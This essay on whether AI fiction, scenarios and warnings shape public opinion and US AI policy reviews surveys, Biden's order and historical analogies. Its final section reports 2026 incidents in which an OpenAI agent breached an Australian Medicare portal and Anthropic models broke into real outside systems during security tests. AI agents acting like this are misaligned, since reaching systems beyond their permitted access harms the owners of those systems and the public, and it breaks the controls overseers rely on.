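President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine in the opening minutes, one weekend at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. If Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, Reed told the Associated Press, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Fortune (2023)). Two days later, a second article in Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden's executive order on AI. Reed had not said that, and his remark suggests that Biden was probably worried before he saw the film.

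The administration was already working on AI policy by then. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed was in charge of AI strategy by the spring of 2023, when he invited Tristan Harris and two colleagues to the White House. Harris later retold the story of Reagan and *The Day After* on his podcast. Fortune reported that Biden's cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and that Biden questioned technology executives himself. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was developing an executive order.

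The order required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Reed described only Biden's mood, and nobody has reported that Biden asked his staff a question after the film, as Reagan is said to have done after *WarGames*. Biden would almost certainly have signed much the same order without the film.

The order didn't last either. In January 2025 Donald Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

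Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others had published that April. No public evidence connects the scenario to a policy decision.

### Experiments on AI fiction

In the best-known experiment, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and described the results on Good Authority. They asked which science fiction films and series people had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

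Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered questions about the films. But nobody watched a film in the experiment, and people choose what they watch, so the films may not have caused the opposition. When asked for their reasons, few people mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans mostly dislike these weapons because of what the weapons might do. Carpenter has also interviewed campaigners about the role of science fiction. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, she writes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data.

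Another survey experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that pictures of menacing film AIs made no difference to support for developing, funding or banning AI. But people who read a short text saying that AI could open a "Pandora's box" were less supportive than people who read one saying that it would bring social progress.

Fiction may do more to shape what people can imagine. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. Many easily described a terrible future with AI, often by naming *Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but when asked for a good one, the students gave short, abstract answers, such as better healthcare. They rarely took the films as predictions, though they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. The sample was small and left out science and technology students,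 but the results resemble German viewers' reactions to *The Day After Tomorrow*, which most thought exaggerated a real danger.

The largest recent effects come from stories that people helped to write about themselves. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that asks people about their lives, then helps them write about how a policy failure would affect them. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the scenario was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts in science funding. In another, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

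| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | A story by an expert | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Writing on an unrelated topic | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | A story by an expert | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Writing on an unrelated topic | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both stories made the risk feel closer by about the same amount, but only the satellite story greatly increased support for a policy. This may be because fewer people had firm views on satellites. The researchers also asked more detailed policy questions in the second experiment, which could explain some of the difference. Neither story was about an AI catastrophe, so the results show only that an AI scenario could have a large effect on opinion, particularly where the public has not yet formed firm views.

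Nobody seems to have surveyed the audience of an AI disaster film before and after a screening, as researchers did for *The Day After*. There also seems to be no published experiment on written scenarios such as *AI 2027*.

### Experiments on factual warnings

Researchers have studied factual warnings about AI more closely than dramatized ones. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a claim that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. One of their concerns was that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity rated it as more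 capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, did not consistently fall, and it stayed higher than their concern about catastrophe. This is fairly good evidence against the editors' fear, at least for people who read a few headlines once.

Longer texts can noticeably change readers' views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people a packet of articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards, readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI, a common theme of such warnings.

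A bigger change seems to have followed a March 2026 talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the estimates of 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 percent. The median exaggerates the change, because people chose between wide ranges and it moved from one range to the next. The average rose only from about 51 to 57 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

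Most of the increase came from people who knew less about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the speaker, Soares, co-wrote the study. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts is plausible. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles about AI safety became only slightly more concerned, and the change was too small to be sure of.

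Worry also doesn't always lead people to want new policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Americans who read about rapid progress in AI expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed.

### The older cases in arguments about AI

People who want to warn the public tend to cite *The Day After*. Aza Raskin assumes that the film worked when he says "we need a Day After for AI." Noah Wilson argues more generally on the Effective Altruism Forum that "public concern drives government action—not the other way around." The Senate rejected the nuclear freeze despite its popularity, which counts against this view.

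Sceptics prefer Y2K as a precedent. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker, like Quiggin, points out that those who had not prepared for it had little trouble. He accepts that some warnings may be true, but writes that "we are vulnerable to techno-apocalyptic delusions" and goes on to criticise fears about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes those fears seriously, objected to this general style of argument in 2024. He said that we can learn very little about AI from one past fear that came to nothing.

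Y2K can also support the opposite conclusion, but the prevention paradox means this requires evidence from before the deadline, such as failed tests. AI companies could supply similar evidence by publishing the dangerous behaviour they find in pre-release tests.

*The Population Bomb* is a warning about remedies as well as forecasts, because Ehrlich believed disaster was close enough to justify coercion. Yudkowsky believes superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Time* in 2023, he called for an international ban on large training runs and wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it. An airstrike on a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that *Fail Safe* depicted, a risk that might be worth taking if he is right about the danger. Unlike Ehrlich, he gives no date, so his forecast is harder to check.

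### Where the comparison with nuclear war fails

Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities when *The Day After* aired, so its viewers could know what such a weapon does to a city. People disagreed about how likely a war was and how to prevent one. With AI, people also disagree about how the catastrophe would happen and when. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for human extinction or something similarly bad, but a mean of 16 percent, so some must have given far higher figures than others. A film has to choose one mechanism, and an expert who finds it implausible may dismiss the whole warning. Nuclear winter is a closer precedent in this respect, because scientists were still arguing about the smoke that would cause it.

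Utilities attacked *The China Syndrome* as soon as it opened, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Such a warning seems more credible because companies don't usually call their own products dangerous. But Hoes and Gilardi note that some critics think talk of extinction helps those companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products already do. Viewers may therefore disagree about whether a film-maker who repeats the warning is helping the industry or opposing it.

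### The 2026 break-ins and the White House accord

Real events are now an alternative to fiction as an explanation for AI policy. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

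On 29 September Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The break-ins came before the accord and could have caused it. *The AI Doc*, the documentary that Harris and Raskin discussed in March, or any earlier story about AI could also have contributed. Some of the policy change had begun before Anthropic's disclosures. The Arms Control Association describes two presidential directives from early June that promoted the use of AI in national security but also included protections against releasing models with undetected flaws.

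*The China Syndrome* and Three Mile Island posed the same problem, with fewer incidents and fewer stories. The content of the commitments gives a slight reason to credit the break-ins rather than the stories, because safety teams and outside auditors are a sensible response to companies losing control of their own tests, whereas most films about rogue AI don't suggest any particular rule. A memo or a participant's account could still show that a story influenced the accord, but none has become public.
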